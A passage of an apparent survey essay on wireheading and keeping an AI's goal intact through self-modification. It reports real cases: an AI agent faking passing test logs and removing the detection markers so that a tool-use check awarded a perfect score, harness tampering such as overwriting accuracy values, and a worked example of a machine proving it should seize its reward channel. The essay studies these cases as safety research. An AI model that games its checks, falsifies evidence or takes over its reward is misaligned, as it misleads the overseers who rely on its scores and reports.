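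The grade inflation is best described as a learned habit. If a model happens to write an unusually high grade, training makes high grades more likely. This raises the running average, which favours still higher grades. The model doesn't need to reason about its reward for this to happen. The external score doesn't influence the process, so training also makes bad answers followed by high grades more likely.

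Even in the experiment's clearest cases of wireheading, a grade of 1 is also little evidence of what the model believes, because training rewarded it for writing that number whatever it thought of the answer. The Honest arm gives better evidence of false belief, since the model got no reward for a high grade there, but any overconfidence in that arm was ordinary error rather than wireheading.

Africa and Ting tested only two small models, and larger ones might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly. They also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or use its answers as training data.

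### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting versions. Each round has four steps:

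1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

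An agent can change its tools and the way it works through a problem, but not the underlying language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the self-editing) or the code that picks parents and maintains the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. The original agent had solved 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Much of this improvement appears to be real, because it carried over to tests not used to select the agents. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When the researchers switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5 per cent.

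Selection made the gain on Polyglot look larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues used only 50 Polyglot tasks during the run, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. The best agent scored only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Picking the top scorer from many agents tends to favour one that was lucky or happened to suit the 50 tasks, so a score can overstate success even when no agent has tampered with it.

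Tampering occurred in a separate experiment, which the researchers ran because the language model had been faking its use of tools. When its input became very long, it sometimes wrote a command and a result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one example, it wrote a log showing six software tests passing in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them.

Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later took its code changes to have passed the tests. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a mind that falsifies its own evidence and then believes it, because the agent relied on a misleading percept it had written itself, as an agent with a delusion box would.

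Sakana AI classifies this as reward hacking, but the false log more likely came from a habit the model learned in its original training. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a log of passing tests is a plausible continuation after a command to run them. Nothing suggests that the agent wrote the log to mislead itself or raise its score. The log could even lower the agent's benchmark score if it led the agent to stop fixing broken code.

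The researchers then asked the system to remove the problem. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point for not faking tool use. If its logs showed no faked tool use, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model.

To detect fake tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the functions that checked for them.

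Agent 114 achieved a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications to its lineage. The second removed the markers, so the model had none to copy into its fake tool calls and the detector found nothing, even though the agent had not solved the problem. Agent 96 reached 1.67 without removing the markers. One method in its lineage was to delete the text of a tool call if the tool had not run.

The researchers could see what agent 114 had done because the archive records every change to the code. If they had looked only at the scores, they would have ranked agent 114 above the agent that had made real progress.

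Agent 114 broke an explicit instruction, which makes its edit look deliberate. But the functions that checked for the markers were hidden, so it could not have read how removing the markers would affect its score. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a move to a "structured format instead of text markers", which is also an ordinary reason to reorganize a log. The model may have made a careless attempt to improve the code, which then received full marks. Whether or not the edit was deliberate, selection explains why the agent ranked so highly.

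Zhang and colleagues mention in passing that agents optimized the score without solving the problem more often when the checking functions were not hidden. This is a little more evidence of deliberate hacking, since it suggests that some agents used what they had read about the check. It does not show that any agent believed it had stopped faking tool use. The perfect score gave the researchers false information, but agent 114 may have had no belief about whether it had stopped.

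The incident also shows a limit of Lenat's remedy. The agent could not change the scoring code, much as Eurisko could not change its protected meta-level. But the scorer relied on a record that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could distort that record without changing the scorer, as in Everitt and Hutter's model of a rigged sensor. To prevent this, the researchers would have had to record tool use somewhere the agent could not edit.

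### Tampering in later self-improving agents

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering in changes to the harnesses of several self-improving agents. A harness is the code around a language model that runs its tools, manages its memory and, in these agents, helps to test and select new versions. They give the example of a large, mostly harmless edit that includes two lines to overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

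Language models had modified the code for their own reward before, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues on this. In a self-improving agent, later versions may inherit the change, so one act of tampering can affect everything the system builds afterwards.

Real edits aren't labelled as tampering or harmless, so to test whether an AI model could identify tampering, the researchers had GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three systems. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to do the same job, but only one broke a rule, for example by recording a result that had not occurred. The researchers then tested various models as auditors and chose GPT 5.6 Luna to examine the released records of five systems. In the tests, Luna was right 89.6 per cent of the time when told which lines to judge. When it had to find the tampering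 itself, it caught 74.9 per cent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These figures are not rates of wireheading, because Wang and colleagues define tampering by what an edit does to the harness, regardless of whether the agent intended it or benefited from it. Their categories also include reading files without permission, attributing a result to the wrong version and leaving out part of a required set. An agent could do any of these by mistake, and without looking more successful.

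Some findings are probably false alarms too. If an iteration contains ten harmless edits and the auditor has an independent 6.3 per cent chance of flagging each one, it has about a 48 per cent chance of flagging at least one. Systems that make larger changes may therefore look worse than they are. But the auditor missed a quarter of the planted cases, so it has probably missed some real ones.

The auditor was also poor at identifying the kind of tampering it had found. In the test where it had to find the bad edits itself, it correctly named the affected part of the harness in 40.2 per cent of cases and the broken rule in 46.0 per cent. It is therefore quite uncertain how many of the findings involved false scores.

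The Darwin Gödel Machine's high rate seems to conflict with its developers' report that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour and that its changes focused on improving its coding. Both could be accurate, because an agent that is trying to code better can carelessly break a rule about how to record its results. ADAS, which has the highest rate, does not edit itself but uses a fixed agent to design other agents, so whatever the auditor found there did not come from a system protecting or flattering itself.

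Wang and colleagues report that tampering often persisted in the lineage that led to a system's best agent. Selection would explain this if the tampering helped those agents score well. But an agent may also inherit tampering that had no effect on scores along with a useful edit. Distinguishing these explanations would require undoing the tampering and testing the agent again. The audit provides no evidence that the agents believed any false scores.

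*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that repeatedly revise themselves, reports that the score a system uses to accept changes can rise while its answers become less correct by an external standard. Wireheading would be expected to produce this gap, but it can also arise when a system merely adapts to a poor test.

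Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers, not the system itself, falsified the measure of success. The researchers gave HyperAgents, a system that can edit its own procedure for improvement, a contaminated set of tasks. HyperAgents responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check, and its successors inherited that instruction.

Most of these systems leave the standard of success outside the part that changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a design in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The reason it gives is that a fixed standard also has weaknesses, since agents can reach its maximum score, exploit a judge's biases or hack the reward. But an evolving evaluator could start giving higher scores for the same work, so that agents appear to improve when they have not. The design therefore adopts a new evaluator only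 after checking it against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. This protects the system only on tasks where such answers exist and the agents cannot alter them.

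## Proving before a change that the goal is preserved

The self-improving agents in the previous section adopted changes that raised a score, so they could adopt a change that did nothing else. A mind could instead refuse every change until it had proved mathematically that the change would leave its goal intact. Sotala credits this defence to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky.

A proof has two advantages over a test. It covers every situation that its assumptions allow, including ones no tester would think of. It also stays reliable over many changes, because a thousand correct proofs from true axioms are as reliable as one, while the small risks of error left by testing add up with each change.

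A mind's acceptance gate is the procedure that decides whether the mind adopts a proposed change. In this proposal, the gate is a proof checker, a fairly simple program that checks a proof line by line and rejects it if any line doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier lines.

### What the theorem has to cover

Suppose the chess robot wants to replace the part of its program that looks for good moves. It could easily prove that the new program contains the same utility function, symbol for symbol, but the proof would be almost worthless because the new program might never use that function. Such a proof also would not prevent the upload's delusion, because the delusion left the upload's goal unchanged.

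A better theorem compares results. It states that adopting the new program leads to at least as much expected utility, by the robot's present utility function, as keeping the old one. To prove this, the robot needs premises about four things:

- the code of both programs, which determines how they behave
- the hardware, including what each instruction does to the memory and how long it takes
- the surroundings, such as how opponents may reply to a move and how likely each reply is
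- the goal, as a formula that assigns a utility to each course of events.

Requiring a proof of this theorem would block most of the changes described so far. If the chess robot fixed its utility at 1, it would play worse afterwards, so it could not prove that the change was harmless. An upload that believed its friends could not die would stop calling ambulances for them, so if its goal was about its friends, the comparison would favor not adopting the delusion. An agent that must prove the theorem before each change resembles the realistic agent in Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues, which knows what each change will do without having to prove it.

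An upload would struggle to use the theorem because a human mind has no utility function written down anywhere. It might manage a narrower proof that new emulation software produces exactly the same output as the old software for every input. That would preserve its goals without stating them, but it would permit only changes that don't affect the upload's behaviour, such as a faster emulation, and not changes such as removing boredom. If the upload wrote down a goal, what it could prove would depend heavily on the wording. With "feel less distress" as its goal, it could probably prove that deleting its attachment to Anna was an improvement.

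### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) details how the original Gödel machine would use proofs. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

The machine runs for *T* steps, a number it may not know in advance. Its memory is a string of bits that includes a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the program. In Schmidhuber's main example, its utility is the total reward it can expect from now on:

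*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].

Here E is the expected value and *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, which the machine receives as part of its input. The initial program consists of an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher.

1. **Axioms.** The proof searcher starts with axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the environment, the initial program and the utility function, along with the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A hardware axiom might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere. A reward axiom might state that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The program has to contain a full description of itself, but this is not circular, since a program can print its own text.
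2. **Proof search.** The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory contains at a given time. This makes it impossible to write an invalid proof. They can also write a candidate replacement program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
3. **Target theorem.** The searcher is looking for a proof that, at some specified time, running *switchprog* gives higher utility than not running it.
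4. **Rewrite.** When it finds one, the machine checks that the specified time has not already passed, waits for it, and hands control to *switchprog*. This program may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher, but not parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probabilities. Each program *w* has a probability *P*(*w*), which is usually lower for longer programs, and in phase *i* it gets up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps in phase 10 and 1,024 in phase 13. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce a proof, it will succeed in phase 13. By the end of that phase, the searcher will have run at most about 16,400 steps across all programs combined.

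A proof of the target theorem must show that running *switchprog* now beats waiting for any replacement the present searcher might find, because a machine that doesn't switch will keep searching and may find something better later. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate the utility of either option exactly. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time it takes to install the new version.

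The theorem does not require the new program to have the same utility function. A Gödel machine could give its successor a different goal if it proved that doing so served its present one, as the AGIs in Miller and colleagues' examples do. The successor might also lack a proof searcher, in which case the completed proof would be the original goal's only remaining protection. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the way a system improves itself may invalidate earlier verification. Schmidhuber answers that a proof of the target theorem already takes into account every later self-change that the present one affects. He is right, but this means the machine must prove something about changes it has not yet generated.

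### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The most valuable change a mind could make is often to become better at reasoning. It can't predict exactly what the improved version will decide, because if it could, it would hardly need the improvement. Reasoning about a smarter successor without predicting its individual actions is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein list it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Someone can expect a strong chess program to win without knowing its moves, and a self-modifying agent needs similar general confidence in its successor.

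Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to formalize such an agent fails, despite the natural argument that the successor acts only on proofs, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good.

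The problem is the second step, "whatever it proves is true". Let *T* be the agent's proof system, φ a statement, and □φ the statement "*T* proves φ". If the successor also uses *T*, the agent has to prove □φ → φ, which means "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem (1955), if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can prove the statement itself.

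The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. Make a new system by adding "φ is false" to *T*. The new system proves that *T* does not prove φ, because φ would then be true.
3. If *T* does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to *T* creates no contradiction. The new system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
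4. By Gödel's theorem, the new system must be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves φ.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes an agent with a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an intelligent but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback. The same rule applies when the suggested action is a change to the agent itself.

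Suppose the suggestion is to install a successor with the same design. The successor will either use its own fallback or act on a proof that some other action is at least as good. To conclude from this that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback, the agent has to know that the successor's proofs are right. By Löb's theorem, it can know this in advance for every possible action only if it can already prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy possible. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

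Adding the missing assumption as an axiom would be worse. If *T* includes □φ → φ for every φ, it includes the case where φ is "0 = 1". That case is equivalent to the statement that *T* is consistent, so *T* now proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the gate could then accept any change, including the one that fixes the chess agent's utility at 1.

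Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal version, the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, it will either press it at the next step or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that the button will get pressed if it waits, so it presses it. The obstacle that stops this agent from trusting its successors therefore also prevents endless procrastination. A good solution has to allow that trust without bringing back the paradox.

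Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, because it can't prove that another Gödel machine with the same axioms is consistent. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing with its current program. Since it can't prove its own axioms consistent, it can't rule out that a contradiction in them would let the unchanged program "prove" its way to the best possible policy by luck.

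The limits of provability did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought that humans can't do much either when no proof of an improvement exists. The Löbian obstacle is a difficult case for this view, because a person who trusts the axioms can easily see that a successor using them will be reliable, yet the machine cannot prove it from those axioms.

### Partial answers

The simplest way round the obstacle is to have each agent trust a slightly weaker system than its own. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ extend *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₆. After seven such steps, the successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, and it is hard to see why anybody would want a self-improving system to trust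 its own reasoning less with each improvement.

They consider another result more promising. Fallenstein had constructed an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each system trusts the next one only about statements that something checkable holds for every length of time, such as "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". The agent can move along this sequence forever, so it can justify any number of rewrites.

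A comparison of expected utilities can take this restricted form if utilities are computable and later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 1 per cent of the total, so calculating over a limited period gives firm bounds on the total. These are considerable restrictions, and Fallenstein and Soares still regarded the problem as open.

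An agent could also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. But one probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle turned out to allow the procrastination paradox.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. The agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will keep its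 $10, so before the toss it has a reason to change itself into one that pays. An updateless agent has no such reason because it would pay anyway.

Their first theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, self-modification can't be an improvement. This assumption excludes cases like those of Miller and colleagues, in which other agents inspect a mind's utility function and treat the mind accordingly. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent to modifying itself.

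This result dissatisfies Demski and colleagues because an agent that has planned every response in advance never has to trust its later self. Real agents must do some of their thinking when a situation arises. Demski and colleagues' second theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time, but it also assumes that the agent's choices are well coordinated.

Demski and colleagues use an example to show why an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. The agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a 1 in 3 chance that its other choice is green, it will press red, although pressing green both times would earn more. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues concede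 that assuming such problems don't arise doesn't explain why an agent should trust itself, so they also try more realistic assumptions. They present all of this as preliminary.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

A more general limit applies to automatic gates, whether or not they use proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that receives the present program *p* and a candidate *q* and always stops with an answer. They call a gate *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Their Theorem 1 states that no such gate can be both.

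They prove it with a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate *q* runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and then does the opposite of what the gate's answer implies:

| Gate's answer on *q* | *q*'s output | *q*'s score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate has accepted a program that is no better |
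| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate has rejected a real improvement |

To run the gate on itself, *q* needs access to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. For example, a chess program could contain a copy of the gate and play well only if the gate would reject it.

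Letting the gate toss coins doesn't avoid Theorem 1. If such a gate had at most a 1 in 3 chance of error on every pair of programs, a computer could work through all the possible tosses and take the more likely answer, which would produce the kind of gate that the theorem rules out. Moser and colleagues also show that asking the gate only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help, because the list can contain a candidate whose behaviour depends on which proposal the gate picks. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but one still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human, or to one that measures only what a program does within a fixed time limit, although such a limited measure can diverge from the real goal.

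These are worst-case results. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs even though no method works for all programs, and a mind could propose only changes that are easy to check. Moser and colleagues also say that useful gates are still possible in restricted settings. Their candidate matters more if the system that proposes changes can predict the gate's answers and would benefit from getting a bad change accepted.

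### Why a gate that demands proofs misses improvements

A gate that demands proofs gives up completeness. It accepts a candidate only if a proof of improvement comes with it, so if its axioms are true, it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement. Moser and colleagues give the Gödel machine as the standard example, and show that every such gate misses infinitely many real improvements under their simple score. The argument goes like this:

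1. A computer could list every change the gate would ever accept, by generating all possible proofs one after another and checking each.
2. No computer could list exactly the real improvements. For a change to be an improvement, the new program must output 1 and the old one must not. Some programs never output 1 because they run forever, and no procedure can list all the programs that never output 1 without including others.
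3. The two lists must therefore differ. Since the gate is sound, the difference consists of real improvements that it misses.
4. If it missed only finitely many, somebody could add them to the first list by hand. A computer could then list all the real improvements, which step 2 rules out.

With this score, the hard part is proving that the old program fails. If the machine can prove that, any better program will eventually stop and output 1, and a record of that run proves that the new program succeeds. For a goal that has to hold forever, such as never making an illegal move, the hard part is proving that the new program succeeds. A single illegal move proves that the old program fails, but no finite record of a run can prove that a new program will never make one, and for some good programs there is no other proof either.

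The infinitely many changes that are missed could be mostly trivial. The Löbian obstacle is probably the more serious problem in practice, because it blocks a kind of change that a self-improving mind would want to make all the time. Still, too much caution is safer for the original goal than too little, because a mind that rejects a good change keeps the goal it has.

### When seizing the reward is a provable improvement

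A proof protects the goal as written. In Schmidhuber's main example, the Gödel machine's utility is the sum of its future rewards, which it receives as inputs. If the machine can control those inputs, it may be able to prove that doing so would increase its utility.

Suppose a Gödel machine plays chess and receives a reward of 3 for each win, encoded as two input bits that are both set to 1. It has 1,000 steps left and a game takes at least 20, so it can earn at most 50 × 3 = 150 by winning. Suppose also that it can send the chessboard program a command that, after 10 steps, sets both bits to 1 at every step, and that the machine's axioms describe all this correctly.

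The searcher now evaluates a replacement program that sends the command, which would earn 990 × 3 = 2,970. To prove the target theorem, it has to show that keeping the present program would earn less, even if that program later found and sent the same command. Suppose it can prove that the present program couldn't make the command take effect until 20 steps from now. The machine could win at most one game in that time, for a reward of 3, and then earn at most 980 × 3 = 2,940, for a total of 2,943. Since this is less than 2,970, the theorem is true, and the machine rewrites itself and stops playing chess.

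The proof, the checker and the axioms are all sound, and the machine's written goal is unchanged. The machine has still wireheaded, because its designers introduced the reward to stand for winning games.

Schmidhuber gives a similar case as an example of an easy proof. In his imaginary environment, a machine earns the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. A few simple axioms let it prove that it should break off a long, unrewarded set-up phase and start pressing. This is a sensible improvement in that environment, as he intends, but the proof would look the same if the lever were a fault that the designers had overlooked.

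He does mention one barrier in his example of a reward axiom, which assumes that only external inputs can change the reward bits, so the machine can't write 1s into its own memory. If the hardware enforces this, it rules out the most direct kind of tampering, but not tampering outside the machine, where the inputs come from. If some instruction could write to those bits, and the hardware axioms described that instruction correctly, they would contradict the reward axiom, and the machine could then prove any target theorem.

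The machine may not need a proof to tamper with its reward. The gate checks replacement programs, but the initial problem solver chooses ordinary actions without proving anything about them. If it is a standard reinforcement learner, it may discover the command to the chessboard program by trial and error and keep using it. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this gap by requiring a proof for every departure from the fallback policy. But if their agent's written utility consisted of reward, it would still accept a proof that seizing the reward was better.

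The remedy is to write the goal in terms of the world, as Hibbard proposed. Schmidhuber's framework allows this, because his utility function can depend on the state of the environment as well as on the machine's memory. If utility is the number of games actually won, sending the command and giving up chess is worth 0, while honest play is worth up to 50. No proof from true axioms could then show that sending the command is better. It would still be difficult for the designers to write such a goal down correctly.

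### False axioms about the world

A goal about the world also depends on true axioms about the world. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the chess machine's goal is to win as many games as possible, and a designer adds the reasonable-looking axiom that the two input bits both read 1 exactly when the machine has just won. The machine can then argue as follows:

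1. If it sends the command, the bits will read 1 at every later step.
2. The bits read 1 exactly when it has just won.
3. If it sends the command, it will therefore win at every later step.

The first premise is true and the reasoning is valid, but the second premise stops being true once the machine tampers with its input. The machine adopts the change because it has "proved" that it will win more games. If another axiom states that a game takes at least 20 steps, the axioms contradict each other about what the command would do, and the machine may be able to prove almost anything about its effects. An upload that treated its memories as proof of what had happened could "prove" in the same way that editing them would bring Anna back.

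The designer could weaken the axiom so that the bits indicate a win only if nobody has interfered with the input. This blocks the argument, but the machine then needs axioms about what counts as interference. If the designer overlooks one way of interfering, the machine is still free to use it.

The machine also cannot easily correct a false axiom by itself. It may replace its axioms only after proving that this would raise its utility, and that proof has to start from the axioms it already has. If they imply that the input is always accurate, they also imply that doubting the input would waste time.

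A Gödel machine can add observations to its proofs, so if it observes something that an axiom rules out, it can derive a contradiction. It could then prove that any replacement program was an improvement. Axioms that give probabilities avoid most such contradictions, and Schmidhuber allows axioms as weak as the assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. But the less the axioms assume about the world, the harder it generally is to prove that a particular change will help.

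Fallenstein and Soares include in their theorem a probability that their model of the agent will stop applying, for instance because something outside interferes with the agent. The agent can then weigh that risk when it compares two actions. But the probability is one of the agent's assumptions, so an agent that sets it far too low will still make the wrong comparison. They also say that formal logic is not a realistic tool for reasoning about the physical world, and that its natural use is to reason about the source code of later versions of the agent. That suggests a more modest role for proof, such as showing that a new subroutine always returns the same answers as the old one. Such a proof requires axioms about code and hardware but none about chess opponents or friends.

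### Statistical confidence instead of proof

In 2025, researchers proposed the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test. It accepts a change only if the results show an improvement at a chosen level of confidence. It also limits the total risk of error across the series of changes and gives each test a share of that total.

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows how such a gate can work. Suppose the old and new versions of a chess program each play *n* games, with scores between 0 and 1, and the games are independent. If the new version is really no better, the chance that its average score comes out at least *d* higher is at most

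e^(−*nd*²/2).

With 1,000 games each and a 1 per cent risk of error, the gate should require a lead of about 0.096. Smaller improvements take many more games to confirm, about 92,000 each for a lead of 0.01 at the same risk.

A 1 per cent risk on every change would soon add up. The gate can instead allow the *k*th change a risk of 1 per cent divided by *k*(*k* + 1). The total risk then never exceeds 1 per cent, however many changes the system tries. If the gate requires a lead of 0.1, the first change needs about 1,060 games and the hundredth about 2,770. The number of games rises slowly because each extra game cuts the chance of error by a constant factor.

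This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry about systems that change themselves very often. A million changes would call for an error rate of one in 100 million for each change, and with a lead of 0.1, reaching that rate takes only about 3,700 games per change. These figures hold only if the test games resemble the games the program will play later, which is a large assumption for a system that keeps changing itself and moving on to new tasks.

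A statistical gate also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because it evaluates a successor by its results and doesn't have to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. It also doesn't conflict with Moser and colleagues' result about randomized gates, which rules out a gate that is usually right about every possible change, good or bad. A statistical gate guarantees only that it will rarely accept a bad change of the kind its tests can measure, and it may reject many good ones.

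A statistical gate gives no more protection than a proof does against a change that takes over the measure of success. Suppose the gate uses the scores that the chess program's own sensor reports. The old version averages 0.8, and the new version has rigged the sensor so that it always reports 1. If the new version's reported scores were no higher on average, a lead of 0.2 over 1,000 games would arise by chance at most about twice in a billion tries. The gate therefore accepts the change, because the evidence that the reported scores have risen is very strong. More games would only strengthen that evidence. To catch the rigged sensor, the gate would need scores from a source that the new version cannot influence.

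## Testing modified copies before adopting a change

A digital mind can collect evidence about a change without proving anything and without trying the change on itself. It can apply the change to a duplicate and see what happens. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered a future in which people can cheaply copy software emulations of human brains, and Sotala credits him with the idea of using such copies to test changes. In Sotala's account, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

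1. The mind makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself.
2. It tries out various modifications on them.
3. It puts each modified copy through intensive tests over a long period.
4. It deletes the copies whose modifications did harm or made no difference, which frees hardware for new ones.
5. It adopts a modification that worked.

Testing is much easier than proof. Even an upload that doesn't understand its own brain can try changes that mimic the effects of drugs or surgery and keep the ones that help.

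The main practical cost is hardware. Sotala cites an estimate that sometime between 2019 and 2044, a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run one upload in real time. At that price, running a million copies at once would cost a trillion dollars. An upload that could afford only a thousand copies at a time would need a thousand years to test all million for a year each. Artificial minds may need far less computing power, so the method probably suits them better.

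Whether a test reveals a harmful change depends on what it measures. Suppose one copy of the grieving upload carries the rule that makes it believe its friends cannot die. This copy does extremely well on a test that measures stress, but if a test has a simulated friend collapse, it may fail by not calling an ambulance. The upload therefore has to choose tests based on its original goal, which includes its friends' welfare as well as its own calm.

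### Wisdom tournaments

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a more demanding test, which he called a wisdom tournament. It was meant to show how a mind would handle problems its designers didn't expect, which ordinary tests don't cover. The AI returns to a problem it has already dealt with and works out whether it would have coped without the safeguards that helped it. If not, it looks for a change that would have let it cope. The change must be general, so it can't contain more advance knowledge of the answer than a human programmer had when first solving the problem.

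An AI can repeat this exercise on the same problem by suppressing its memory of the solution. In the harshest version, the altered AI runs on unreliable simulated hardware with random faults in its software. It receives false information about facts and ethics, faces situations that tempt it to do harm for a good end, and has an instinct to kill. An AI that still behaved well under these conditions would probably cope with many faults that nobody planned for.

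Running an altered mind like this could be dangerous, as could running Shulman's copies, because a copy whose goal has changed may try to escape from the test. Yudkowsky considered a sandbox, software that confines another program, only one small barrier. He tentatively suggested that the AI instead imagine the altered version in detail. The AI would see all of the altered version's thoughts while keeping its own private, and would stop that version if it began planning to break out. But this works only for a mature AI, because an imagined copy is only as accurate as the AI's understanding of itself.

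He also suggested two layers of protection. The first should handle problems twice as bad as the AI expects, and the second, problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever fails, the AI should stop holding tournaments, perhaps permanently. He was less worried about tests of ordinary reasoning that don't change the AI's goals, and thought even a young AI could run those.

### What a clean record shows

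Suppose a modified copy passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. The record therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the copy fails no more than about once in 1,000 tests. If the copy then makes a million similar decisions, it could still get a thousand of them wrong. One wrong decision may be enough for a chess agent to wirehead if it can fix its utility at 1 with a single command.

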